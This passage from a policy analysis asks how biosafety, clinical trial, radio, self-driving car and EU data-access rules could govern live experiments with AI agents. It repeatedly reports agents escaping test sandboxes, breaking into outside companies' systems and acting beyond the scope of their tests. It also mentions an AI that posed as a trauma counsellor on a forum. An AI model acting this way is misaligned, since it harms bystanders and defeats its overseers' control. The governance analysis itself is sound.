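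In 2026 a jury convicted the company's founder, Jia Bei Zhu, on 12 counts involving fraud, faulty medical devices or a false statement to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of the counts concerned keeping pathogens. In *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, says that the FDA, CDC and FBI traced the stored pathogens to a failed attempt to manufacture tests and found that the pathogens posed no risk to humans. It is unclear how the agencies could be sure of this, given that CDC had earlier refused to test samples. Zhu's lawyers have asked for a new trial, and in October the court scheduled his sentencing for 14 December. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, reports that he also has ties to an illegal laboratory in that city.

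The Reedley case is weaker evidence for wider registration than it looks, because Zhu probably would not have registered under a broader law. He was already hiding from existing regulators. He changed the company's name and moved it to escape a lawsuit, and he gave investigators a false identity. A broader law could still have made it an offence to keep the pathogens without permission and given CDC the power to enter the building.

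Canada's law is broader and requires a licence for all potentially dangerous pathogen research, including research on newly engineered organisms that appear on no list, according to *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from biosafety. Applicants assess the risks at each stage, from planning the research to sharing its results, and explain how they would control them. Canada also keeps a list of pathogens that are subject to its strictest rules. A Canadian laboratory with the contents of the Reedley freezers would probably have needed a licence.

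The American list covers genetically modified versions of the agents on it, but not an unlisted virus that a scientist makes more dangerous. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think such organisms pose the largest biological risks, so they prefer Canada's approach. That approach requires more of a regulator, though, because well-informed experts disagree about the danger of an organism that nobody has made yet.

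### Does registration prevent accidents?

By 2016, when it had around 300 registrants, the Select Agent Program had suspended or revoked the registrations of about 10 laboratories. By late 2021 it had also prevented about 10 experiments in its hazardous categories. Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who collected both figures from earlier studies, conclude that the programme has made risky behaviour less likely. They also interviewed three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme and considered registration very effective. These officials know the system well, but they are not neutral judges of it because they helped to run it.

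The suspensions and revocations averaged less than one a year over more than a decade. They show that inspectors found serious violations and could stop the work, but not how many accidents would have followed. The blocked experiments are more direct evidence, because somebody wanted to run them and would presumably have run at least some. Both figures leave out anyone who never applied because they expected a refusal.

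In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, which could mean that the laboratories were careful or the inspectors were lenient. The programme also reports that, since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no known illness among the public. This is a good record, but nobody knows what would have happened without registration.

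In 2024 registered laboratories reported 83 "releases", which include any accident that exposes a worker, and provided health services, such as monitoring or antibiotics, to 69 people. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 releases and provided health services to 876 people. Registration explains little of the difference, because unregistered laboratories are typically diagnostic ones, which may find a dangerous organism in a patient's sample after somebody has already handled it on an open bench. The law then requires them to destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory, usually within seven days. Someone who rents an AI model without knowing what it can do is in a similar position, and a rule that depends on knowing the hazard would protect bystanders poorly.

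Registered laboratories make mistakes too. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax that it thought was dead. The mistake resembles the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests. Some holders of select agents never register. Since 2003, CDC has counted at least 100 cases in which these agents turned up at places not registered for them.

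### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the programme a good precedent for licensing AI because it covers research as well as finished products and mostly leaves low-risk work alone. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests, which supports the case for covering research. But a regulator who tried to copy the programme would have trouble with the first step, listing what the rules cover.

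Plague will be about as dangerous next year as it is now, and microbiologists agree on how to identify it. The danger of an AI agent depends on its model, tools and goal, and on whether its filters are on. There is no agreed list of dangerous combinations. A regulator could list models instead, and a list that included Mythos 5 would have covered nine of AISI's 10 bad runs. But somebody has to discover that a model is dangerous before it can be listed, and new models appear every few weeks. The government has amended the section that contains the main list of human pathogens nine times since March 2005, roughly once every two years.

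A risk assessment on the Canadian model would not require a list of every hazard, but it can also go out of date, as AISI's judgement about open internet access did. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest combining a list with risk assessments, and think AI development may have to slow or pause until the assessments become more reliable. They also expect governments to find it harder to hire qualified inspectors for AI than for biology.

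Controlling who has a copy is also harder for some AI models than for pathogens. Plague bacteria multiply, but sending them to another laboratory takes a courier and a registered recipient, and the programme approved only 231 transfers of all select agents in 2024. Some AI developers publish their models' files, which anyone can then download and copy. Others keep their models on their own servers and rent access to customers. These developers could check that a customer is registered before turning off the filters, much as a supplier checks before shipping plague. This check may be the easiest part of the programme to apply to AI, though it would no longer restrict any capability that a freely downloadable model also had.

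Tying the certificate to one location makes less sense for agents than for pathogens. Inspectors could visit a test facility like the ones Irregular built, and a responsible official there could have the power to stop every run. In the charity experiment, inspectors would find only a few laptops and a rented account. Requiring the official to be physically present would also achieve little, because someone reading the logs from another country would be more useful than someone on site who wasn't monitoring them.

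Physical barriers contain bacteria more reliably than software contains agents, because agents can look for flaws in their containment and bacteria can't. OpenAI's agents, for example, found their own way out. A sandbox that passes inspection with one model may fail with the next, so a three-year certificate would last far too long for agents.

In both fields, an accident can harm people far from where it started, as the package that Mythos 5 published did. AI agents are easier to stop than an epidemic unless they copy themselves onto other people's computers, though switching an agent off doesn't recover stolen passwords. None of the agent incidents described earlier killed anyone, while several pathogens on the select agent list could kill on a large scale. Three barriers and a 15-minute police response are reasonable for plague, but a comparable burden would be hard to justify for 20 AI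 agents that send fundraising emails.

The programme is also designed to keep pathogens away from the public. If one gets past a laboratory's primary barriers, the laboratory must report it immediately. In a deliberate live experiment, the agents are among the public from the first day, and the experiment would be pointless otherwise. The programme is therefore a reasonable model for hacking tests that are supposed to stay sealed, but a poor one for the AI Village or the charity plan. Biosafety rules give the people running those two projects very little guidance on what risks they may impose on strangers or who else has to agree.

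## How do clinical trial rules decide who may sponsor a trial?

A drug trial deliberately puts people at risk, because the only way to find out whether a drug works is to give it to someone. Every trial therefore needs a sponsor to take responsibility for it. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) allows the sponsor to be an individual, a drug company, a government agency, a university or any other organization. Sponsorship is equally open under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Clinical Trials Regulation, and under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of a standard that drug regulators in many countries share.

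Under clinical trial rules, regulators judge the proposed experiment more than the organization running it. Permission for a trial covers a particular drug and plan, so even a company with a perfect record has to apply again for its next drug. A biosafety certificate, by contrast, covers a laboratory for up to three years.

The requirements also depend on how risky the trial is. American researchers can usually study a drug already on sale without applying to the FDA, as long as they don't significantly increase its risks and aren't trying to change its label or advertising. They still need ethics review and consent. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter requirements for trials that use approved drugs in approved ways. The Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) shows that the proposal would not change who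 may sponsor a trial.

### One trial from start to finish

Suppose the start-up that wanted to develop a plague vaccine now has one and plans to try it on 40 healthy Americans. Its application lists the company's name and address and the people who will monitor the trial and review safety reports. It also includes the results of laboratory and animal tests, a description of how the company makes the vaccine, and a detailed plan of the trial, called the protocol. The start-up doesn't have to show that it is the right type of organization.

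The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". It can impose one if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running the trial are not qualified, or if the application has too little information to judge the risk. Article 60 of the AI Act similarly lets testing go ahead if the authority does not respond. European authorities take about two months to review a clinical trial application, or three if they ask for more information.

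An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, also has to approve the plan. It is an independent committee of medical professionals and lay people. The Zurich researchers were free to disregard their committee's advice about the Reddit experiment, but an American drug trial can't start without the board's approval.

The start-up then chooses investigators, the individuals who direct the trial at each site. In the United States, investigators need suitable training and experience, and they sign a commitment to supervise the work personally. The FDA can disqualify those who break the rules repeatedly or deliberately. In the EU, an investigator must be a doctor or belong to another profession that the country accepts for investigators. This requirement is the closest the rules come to a status-based restriction, and it is based on a person's profession rather than the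 type of organization they work for.

A small company usually hires a contract research organization to do much of the work. American rules let a sponsor transfer any of its duties to this contractor in writing, and the contractor then answers to the FDA for them as if it were the sponsor. The sponsor keeps any duty that the document doesn't mention. European law is stricter on sponsors. Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014*, a sponsor may delegate every task by written contract but remains responsible for participants' safety. If a trial has several sponsors, they share any responsibility that their contract doesn't assign.

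During the trial, an investigator who learns of a serious adverse event, such as a volunteer going into hospital, must report it to the sponsor immediately in the United States and within 24 hours in the EU. The sponsor has seven days to tell the authorities if the vaccine may have caused an unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious and unexpected reactions. An American sponsor that concludes the risk is unreasonable has to stop the trial within five working days. The FDA can order a hold by telephone, and EU countries can suspend a trial or withdraw its authorization.

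If the start-up extends its trial to France, it also needs a legal representative in the EU who is responsible for making sure it meets its obligations, though member states can choose to accept a contact person instead. A foreign sponsor of a trial in the United States needs someone with an American address to countersign its application. The operator of the matplotlib agent could not have run a drug trial anonymously under either system.

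EU countries must also ensure that insurance or a similar guarantee covers harm to participants, and the sponsor must use it. American trial rules do not require insurance. In Europe, the start-up normally has a year after the trial ends to submit a summary of the results, with a version for lay readers, and it must keep the trial's records for at least 25 years. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable duty to publish what happened in their tests.

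American law also prevents drug companies from calling their experiments products. Any use of a drug counts as an experiment unless the drug is already on the market and a doctor is using it in ordinary practice. Sponsors may not sell or test-market an experimental drug, although the FDA sometimes lets them charge enough to recover their costs. AI law has no default rule that treats the use of a system as an experiment.

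### One person as sponsor and investigator

A person who both starts and directs a trial is legally called a sponsor-investigator. Under American rules, a sponsor-investigator must be an individual. A university that uses its own staff to run a trial it has started is an ordinary sponsor, and those staff are investigators. A professor can therefore run a trial in her own name, but she takes on the duties of both sponsor and investigator. European law also lets the sponsor and the investigator be the same person.

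The professor who designed the charity experiment and ran its 20 agents would be a sponsor-investigator. So would a hobbyist who did the same at home, if the regulator accepted their training and experience. Nobody has established what training someone needs to supervise AI agents, and there is no professional licence for it. A regulator might be tempted to accept a university post as a substitute, which would make a rule that is open to anyone qualified depend on status instead.

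The sponsor normally monitors the investigator, who may be too attached to the experiment to stop it, so combining the two roles removes a check. Some universities try to compensate. At the University of Arizona, an ethics board must be satisfied that a sponsor-investigator knows the duties and has adequate procedures (*Sponsor Investigator Responsibilities*, 2020). For an agent experiment, a board could ask who besides the sponsor-investigator can stop the agents.

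An academic who studies a company's drug rarely has the company's data on how the drug is made and how toxic it is. The FDA ordinarily lets her rely on the company's file if the company agrees. A similar arrangement would be useful for AI, because a developer could file its safety tests of a model once and hundreds of small teams could refer to them.

The arrangement would also let developers block research that might embarrass them, even if the law allowed individuals to apply. In a clinical trial, if the manufacturer won't let an academic rely on its safety file, she ordinarily has to supply the technical information herself or find it in published research. She might be able to do that for an AI model whose files anyone can download, but not for one that a company keeps on its own servers. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring developers to let applicants rely on their safety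 files.

### Who would have been the sponsor of Anthropic's tests?

The break-ins during Anthropic's tests involved Anthropic, its testing partner Irregular and the companies whose systems the models entered. According to BTW, a technology news site, Anthropic set the targets and Irregular operated the environment. If something like trial law had applied, Anthropic would have been the sponsor, because it initiated the tests and wanted the results. Irregular would have been its contractor:

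| Role | Who would hold it | What they would owe | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Anthropic | Vet the contractor, monitor the test, report harm and stop if necessary | It discovered the break-ins later, by searching old records |
| Investigator | A named person, probably at Anthropic | Direct the test personally and report serious harm immediately | Nobody watched closely enough to intervene |
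| Contractor | Irregular | Perform the duties in its contract and report incidents to the sponsor | Its environment had an internet connection that Anthropic did not know about |
| Participant | Nobody | No duties, but a right to information, a choice and compensation | The outside companies had not agreed to anything |

BTW attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Trial law is well suited to such mistakes because the sponsor keeps every duty it has not transferred in writing. Under that rule, checking the connection would have been Anthropic's job unless the contract assigned it to Irregular. If the contract did, the American approach would make Irregular answerable to the regulator, and the European approach would keep Anthropic responsible as well.

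Meta blamed its own incident on "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular accepts in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few cases. In a European drug trial, the sponsor would remain responsible for safety even if a contractor made a mistake. Under the same rule, Meta might recover money from Irregular, but it would still have to explain to the regulator how it had overseen Irregular's work.

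The roles depend on what each organization does in a particular experiment. If Irregular had rented Meta's model for its own research, Irregular would have been the sponsor and Meta only the manufacturer. AISI planned and ran its exercise in July, so it would have been the sponsor, and the staff who directed the runs would have been investigators. A government institute would have had the same duties as a company.

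Agent trials would need much shorter reporting deadlines. Anthropic stopped the affected tests on 23 July but did not tell Irregular and the three outside organizations until 27 July, apparently two days before the similar failure in OpenAI's test. A regulator that heard from Anthropic on the first day could have called every developer that used Irregular's environments and put their tests on hold. Under the drug rules, Anthropic would have had at least seven days to report, so the regulator might not have found out in time.

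These deadlines also start only when the sponsor learns of the problem or recognizes that it must report the problem. Anthropic did not find the January 2026 break-in until August, so even a one-hour deadline would have made little difference to that victim. For agents, monitoring during the test probably matters more than rapid reporting afterwards.

However, none of the duties in the table would have applied until something went wrong, because both companies believed the test was sealed. American trial rules largely exempt drugs used only in laboratory tests or on laboratory animals, and a sealed hacking test is the nearest equivalent.

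Under similar rules, AISI's exercise would have needed permission because its staff deliberately connected the agents to the internet. Sponsors must submit any change that significantly affects a trial's safety before making it. Replacing an older model with Mythos 5 would presumably count, so AISI would have had to reconsider its outdated judgement about open internet access, though the regulator might have made the same mistake.

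### Why bystanders are not participants

A participant in a drug trial either receives the drug or belongs to a comparison group. The investigator knows who the participants are and has normally explained the risks to them. When the charity agents email a stranger, the team may not know the person's name until afterward. A company whose server an agent enters cannot be a participant, because the definition covers only human beings.

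The rules partly cover people outside the trial. American investigators have to tell the ethics board about unexpected problems that put participants "or others" at risk. Applicants also have to assess the drug's effects on the environment or claim an exemption. But *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* requires compensation only for participants, so anyone else would have to rely on ordinary liability law. This makes sense for most drugs, which mainly affect the people who take them. In a live experiment with agents, though, most of the harm may fall on people who have never heard of the experiment.

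A law on agents could define a participant as anyone whom an agent contacts or whose system it changes. The clinical trial requirements for insurance and incident reports would then carry over fairly easily, but the requirement for prior consent still would not.

Experiments with agents could also start small, as drug trials do. The first phase of testing a new drug usually involves 20 to 80 people, and later phases expand to hundreds and then thousands. The charity team could let its agents write to 50 people, read every reply and only then allow 500 messages. This would limit the number of people who suffered from a bad design, though it would not give the first 50 a choice. It would be less useful against rare failures. If one message in 1,000 did serious harm, 50 messages would have about a 5% chance of revealing the problem.

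### Could someone else give permission?

The owner of a website can agree to let agents use it. This would work well for a company that wants to test its own online shop. The team could also restrict its agents to sites whose owners had agreed, which would be a good rehearsal for the charity agents. However, this restriction would exclude most of the strangers the team hopes to reach, and it would offer no protection if an agent got around it.

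A site owner's permission gives less protection to the people who use the site. A forum's moderators, for example, can't easily decide for millions of members whether a machine may study them. The Clinical Trials Regulation has a procedure for a somewhat similar problem in cluster trials, where researchers assign treatments to whole groups, such as the patients of different hospitals. Under this procedure, patients count as having consented if they received the information beforehand and did not object. The researchers may use only approved drugs in approved ways and may do nothing beyond standard treatment.

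On r/changemyview, the equivalent would have been a prominent notice before the experiment and an easy way to opt out. This would have given members a real choice, although people who know that some comments come from an AI may respond to them differently. A notice still would not have justified everything the Zurich team did, because an AI posing as a trauma counsellor is hard to describe as the forum's equivalent of standard treatment.

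Researchers could also tell people afterwards. European law allows this for emergency trials. A doctor can enrol an unconscious patient and seek consent later if the condition came on suddenly, the trial could benefit the patient directly, the extra risk is minimal, and the doctor knows of no earlier objection. The later consent is for staying in the trial. The charity plan would fail most of these tests, since its recipients can be asked for consent beforehand and are unlikely to gain anything from the experiment.

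Notifying people after an experiment still helps them. A company that learns of a break-in can change its passwords, even if nobody asked its permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic notified everyone affected by its incidents. But experimenters can notify only the people they can identify. The charity team could write to everyone its agents had emailed, if it kept records, but it would never know who had read a forum post.

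A waiver of consent from an ethics board looks more promising for modest experiments. American boards can waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm people's rights and welfare. The charity plan might qualify if its agents said they were AI, sent few messages and stopped when someone asked them to. Asking for consent first would mean sending each stranger an unsolicited email, and receiving such emails is most of what the experiment would involve for them.

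A hacking exercise on the open internet should not qualify for this kind of waiver. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of AISI's test in about a fifth of its runs, and few boards could call that a minimal risk. The American exception for emergency research allows riskier trials but has a stricter procedure. The sponsor has to file a separate application and wait for the FDA's written permission. If an ethics board refuses, the sponsor has to tell the FDA and any other board considering a similar study, which makes it harder to seek out a more lenient board.

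Requiring review by an ethics board need not exclude people outside universities. The American trial rules require a board that meets federal standards, but it doesn't have to belong to the sponsor's institution, so a hobbyist could in principle pay an independent board to review the charity plan. The board would need members who understand network security as well as research ethics, because they couldn't tell from a consent form that somebody had left a test machine connected to the internet.

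## Where are live experiments already reserved for certain kinds of organization?

Three sets of rules list the kinds of organization that may apply: those for an American licence for radio experiments, California's permits for testing self-driving cars, and a European scheme that gives researchers access to online platforms' internal data. All three also require applicants to prove other things, and their lists exclude fewer organizations than they appear to. Biosafety and clinical trial rules, by contrast, let almost any kind of organization apply.

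### Radio experiments

Radio spectrum is a shared medium, like the web, and one user's test can disturb everyone else. A badly planned transmission might block phone calls or an ambulance crew's radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, therefore requires authorization for experimental transmitters. The FCC's *Radio Experimentation and Market Trials* (2013) introduced a "program" licence, which lets certain institutions run many experiments under one authorization. The current rules, in the FCC's *Experimental Radio Service*, accept five kinds of applicant:

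- colleges and universities with an accredited graduate research programme in engineering
- research laboratories
- hospitals and other health care institutions
- manufacturers of radio equipment
- manufacturers that build radio equipment into other products.

A hobbyist can't get this licence, and neither can a university without the right engineering programme, unless it fits another category. Qualifying as a "research laboratory" may not be hard, because the rules don't define the term.

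An applicant on the list must also control the area where it will experiment and have institutional processes for managing a wide variety of research. It needs expertise in managing spectrum, or a partner that has it.

The main advantage of the licence is speed. The holder can start each experiment without specific approval ten days after posting a notice on a public website. The notice gives the place, the frequencies, the power and the steps the holder will take to avoid interference. Anyone licensed to use the same frequencies can object during those ten days, and the FCC expects the two sides to negotiate, but only the FCC can block the experiment. It can also change or stop an experiment at any time without a hearing. Within 30 days of finishing, the holder reports the results and any interference.

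Each experiment must also have a person, called a "stop buzzer" in the rules, who is available throughout and can end all transmissions immediately. If an experiment causes harmful interference to an established service, the holder must stop as soon as it knows, and must satisfy the FCC before resuming. Experiments that might affect mobile phones, emergency alerts or public safety radio need a plan for warning other users and ending any harm quickly. The plan must also provide another way to carry out vital safety functions in the meantime.

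People and organizations outside the five categories have two other routes:

| | Program licence | Conventional licence | Special temporary authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | The five kinds of institution, if they pass the extra tests | Any qualified person, including an individual | Any qualified person, including an individual |
| What it covers | Many experiments in one area | One project, or several closely related ones | One short experiment |
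| How long it lasts | Five years | Normally two years, at most five | At most six months |
| When work can start | Ten days after each notice | When the FCC grants the licence | When the FCC grants the request, normally made at least ten days ahead |

A hobbyist who wants a conventional licence has to describe the experiment in detail and explain how it could advance radio technology or explore something new. So the procedure depends mostly on the applicant's status. The FCC reviews a listed institution once and then relies on notices, but it reviews everyone else project by project. This resembles the earlier calculation's option of admitting labs unchecked and inspecting the rest, except that the FCC checks the labs too.

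Listed institutions also have to use a conventional licence for some work, including product development, market trials and anything they need to keep secret. The FCC can demand information to check that holders of program licences are "actually conducting experiments", and can take the licence away if they are not. A company with a privileged research licence might be tempted to call its products experiments, while a permit for agent experiments would encourage companies to do the opposite.

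An AI regulator could copy the two-speed procedure fairly easily. A university with good logs and a security team might post a notice before each experiment, while the charity team applied for one project at a time. But the FCC can give its licensees this much freedom partly because radio signals weaken with distance, so most of a test's effects stay near the site. The charity's agents would be emailing strangers. The closest equivalent to a test site under the team's control would be a set of websites whose owners had agreed to take part.

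The ten-day notice would also protect fewer people in agent experiments than it does in radio. The FCC knows who holds a licence for a given frequency and place, and those licence holders have the expertise to spot a problem. The people whom 20 agents might email don't know to check a website.

The stop buzzer would be worth copying, but it would need a rule for when to press it, because a person on call can dismiss an alarm, as happened at OpenAI.

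An experimenter doesn't need a radio licence if the transmission is "fully contained" in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, or in a similar shielded chamber. The exemption depends on whether the signal is contained, and the experimenter's belief that it is does not appear to count. If an AI law used the same wording, OpenAI and Anthropic would have been running unlicensed live experiments from the moment their agents got out. That would give testers a strong reason to check their sandboxes. The rule would be harsher for AI than for radio, because a sandbox is harder to check than a cage, which an engineer can test for leaks by walking round it with a receiver.

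### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car on a public road is a live experiment involving pedestrians who never agreed to it. California allows vehicles to run in autonomous mode on public roads only under state rules, which it revised in April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, allow only a "manufacturer" to get a testing permit.

The definition of "manufacturer" covers car companies, firms that make self-driving technology, and any "person" who installs it in a vehicle. Three engineers who left a university and fitted a second-hand car with self-driving sensors and software would therefore be a manufacturer, and apparently so would one engineer working alone. A university department that fitted out a car this way would also qualify.

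The definition does exclude people who want to test a car that someone else built. The manufacturer has to conduct the tests, and the person in the driver's seat must be its employee, contractor or designee, so a safety group would need a robotaxi company's cooperation to examine the company's cars on the road. Third-party evaluators of AI models often depend on developers in the same way, and Article 60 of the AI Act has a similar limit.

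Being a manufacturer only allows the three engineers to apply. They must first test the car under controlled conditions that resemble the roads and weather they plan to drive in, and reasonably conclude that it is safe. They must also show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. Finally, they must submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It covers cybersecurity and incident response as well as driving, and the DMV can ask outside experts to review it.

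The driver must have training and at least three years with a valid licence. A drink-driving conviction in the past ten years disqualifies a driver, as does causing a crash that injured someone. The driver must be able to take over immediately.

The application fee is $3,600 for a two-year permit covering up to ten vehicles and 20 drivers. A small team could afford that, although Uber once took its test cars to Arizona rather than apply. The $5 million requirement is probably the main obstacle, unless the engineers' precautions satisfy an insurer. It is the same for one car as for several hundred, so it is demanding for a three-person team and may be too low for a large fleet.

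The engineers need a second permit to test without anyone in the driver's seat. They can apply only after their cars have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads with a test driver. Slow vehicles need 10,000 miles and heavy trucks need 500,000, up to 400,000 of which can be driven elsewhere. The engineers then have to monitor each car continuously and answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. If an emergency official tells them to keep out of an area, they must redirect their cars within two minutes. They must also send local authorities a list of the roads, times and number of vehicles, but they do not need the authorities' agreement.

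The mileage requirement is better at finding common faults than rare ones, so the rest of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case. A car that averaged one serious crash every 17,000 miles would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one, and ordinary drivers go much further than that between serious crashes.

A supervised stage would have similar strengths and weaknesses for agents. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of AISI's exercise in about a fifth of its runs, so 20 supervised runs would very probably have exposed the problem. The same 20 runs would almost certainly have exposed nothing at the rate in Anthropic's first review, which was about one bad run in 23,500. Supervision also takes more people when there are more agents. The charity team might manage one watcher for each of its 20 agents, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands. An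 agent can also send a message or run a command before a person has finished reading what it did last.

One provision in California's autonomous vehicle rules selects organizations by status. The state generally bars heavier autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers, but it exempts small buses weighing less than 14,001 pounds if a public body or an independent higher-education institution operates them or is a partner in the operation. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* presents this as a new route for innovation in public transport. Even a start-up with an excellent safety record needs a partner such as a city or college to run one of these buses, and the exception doesn't require that partner to know anything about self-driving technology. The partner might make the bus safer if it checked the start-up's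 work. If it only lent its name, it would add little beyond giving injured passengers a second organization to complain to.

Otherwise, the manufacturer label mainly identifies who is responsible for the vehicle. The insurance, safety case and test miles provide the safeguards that people might expect from a status-based rule. When a manufacturer causes concern, the California DMV can now restrict its fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather conditions it drives in. An AI regulator with similar powers could cut an experiment from 20 agents to five, or bar the agents from certain sites, without ending the experiment.

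The label is harder to apply to agents. A team that adds scaffolding to a rented model resembles the engineers who install self-driving equipment, so a similar definition would make it responsible for the whole agent. But unlike those engineers, who can test and change their own software, the charity team can't inspect the model it rents, and the developer may update it halfway through the month.

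### Vetted researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has stricter status requirements. Under Article 40, "vetted researchers" can obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as election interference. The platform must provide the data once a national regulator requests it on the researcher's behalf. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must belong to a research organization and be independent from commercial interests. They must also disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it for a suitable study, and publish the results free of charge.

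The definition of a research organization comes from an EU copyright directive. It covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main aim is research, provided that they are non-profit, reinvest their profits in research or have a recognized public-interest mission. A nonprofit evaluator might therefore qualify, but an unaffiliated individual can't.

The scheme has started slowly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set the detailed procedure, which took effect on 29 October 2025. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* summarizes an Irish survey in which 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 by 19 May 2026. That is about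 a seventh of the pace the surveyed researchers expected. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference in mid-September that regulators had not yet approved any applications.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's rejected application in *If at first you don't succeed*. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, told them that they had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, they had not given enough detail about data security, their independence or why they needed the data.

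They had also failed to prove their status, although all three worked full time at Dutch universities. Some of their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. A translation would fix this clerical mistake, but it shows that checking status across borders can take a regulator more than a few minutes.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and consider the standards reasonable for such sensitive data. They now see an application as coming from the institution, represented by a researcher, because preparing one takes lawyers, security staff and data protection officers. A university is more likely than a hobbyist to employ such people, but the regulator still requires the security plan. The FCC uses status to shorten its reviews, whereas under Article 40 status determines who may apply, and the regulator then examines everything else as well. One published rejection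 is too little evidence to show which criterion causes most of the delay. The burden also falls unevenly across countries, since Ireland is responsible for 15 of the about 25 services covered.

A second route lets researchers without an affiliation apply directly to the platform, but only for data that is already public, such as posts. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that, in a decision fining X, the Commission said platforms can't turn researchers away merely for lacking an affiliation. The platforms still make the first decision, and Bruns describes figures showing that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters. A law on agents that left permission to the developers would probably produce similar differences.

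Article 40 contains little about how to keep an experiment safe, because a vetted researcher only receives data. The researcher could leak or misuse the data, but can't cause a platform's users to receive a false email. The requirement to publish would be easier to apply to live agent experiments, and would cover results that companies might prefer not to release.

Unlike the FCC's and California's conditions, independence from commercial interests is not a stand-in for skill or money. A law that forces companies to hand over private data needs to stop their competitors and advertisers from using it, so the applicant's motive matters in itself. Applied to live experiments, the same condition would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Irregular, and admit the University of Zurich. It would have barred most of the organizations behind the break-ins of 2026 and allowed the Reddit study, whereas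 a rule favouring established labs would have done the opposite. But developers need to test their own models, and it would be perverse to bar them from finding out whether an agent they built is dangerous while allowing others to do so.

The more useful part of Article 40 may be the right to data it gives those who qualify. A vetted status for AI research could similarly oblige developers to let universities and independent evaluators test models without filters. Bruns notes that the EU has already designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so vetted researchers can in principle request some of OpenAI's internal data, though perhaps not data about tests of unreleased models. Extending the right from data to models would also give more people access to models without filters, and a university that can keep data secure may still be unable to contain a model like Mythos 5.

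## What would a restriction cost open research?

A law might allow only frontier developers, third-party evaluators and government institutes to run live experiments with AI agents. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could still study agents in sealed environments and analyse other people's experiments, but they could not let an agent write to a stranger. How much such a law would harm open research depends on how much outsiders learn from live experiments that they could not learn another way.

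### What outsiders have found

A ban on live experiments would not have stopped two of the most important discoveries of 2026. One group of researchers linked OpenAI to the RubyGems attack and another found its agents on a German wiki, both by studying packages and posts that the agents had left in public. OpenAI had disclosed neither episode.

The AI Village's findings depended on letting agents act in the real world. They include the errors in its agents' emails to strangers and Tekofsky's report that more capable models raised less money. A company that sells agents has little reason to publish either result. Few of the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued have published safety evaluations available. For the rest, outsiders who test the products among real people may be the public's only independent source of evidence about their safety.

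A restriction would also make results harder to replicate. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of AISI's exercise in nine of 43 runs. Even if the runs had been independent, which they weren't, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. A second team using different prompts could help show whether the model or the exercise caused the problem. If only a few organizations could run such tests, the second team would probably rely on the same developers for access, and perhaps on the same supplier for its test environment.

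### The limits researchers already face

Outside researchers already depend on developers to tolerate their tests, even though they don't need a regulator's permission. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside testing. Terms of service barred researchers from "jailbreaking" a model (getting past its safeguards), even to assess a threat to national security. Anyone who did so could lose their account, and with it all access to a model that runs only on the company's servers. Some companies had special access programmes for researchers, but generally chose who could join. The review covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so individual policies may have changed since.

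Researchers also face some risk of a lawsuit. Klyman and colleagues worry that companies could use American hacking law, or the part of copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks, against people who test their models. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by the New York Times, it alleged that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) observes that much of the published safety research comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they assess. Less connected researchers may be unwilling to risk breaking the companies' terms of service. A rule based on an organization's status would therefore add a legal barrier for many of the researchers whom those terms already discourage.

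More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbour". The proposal has two parts:

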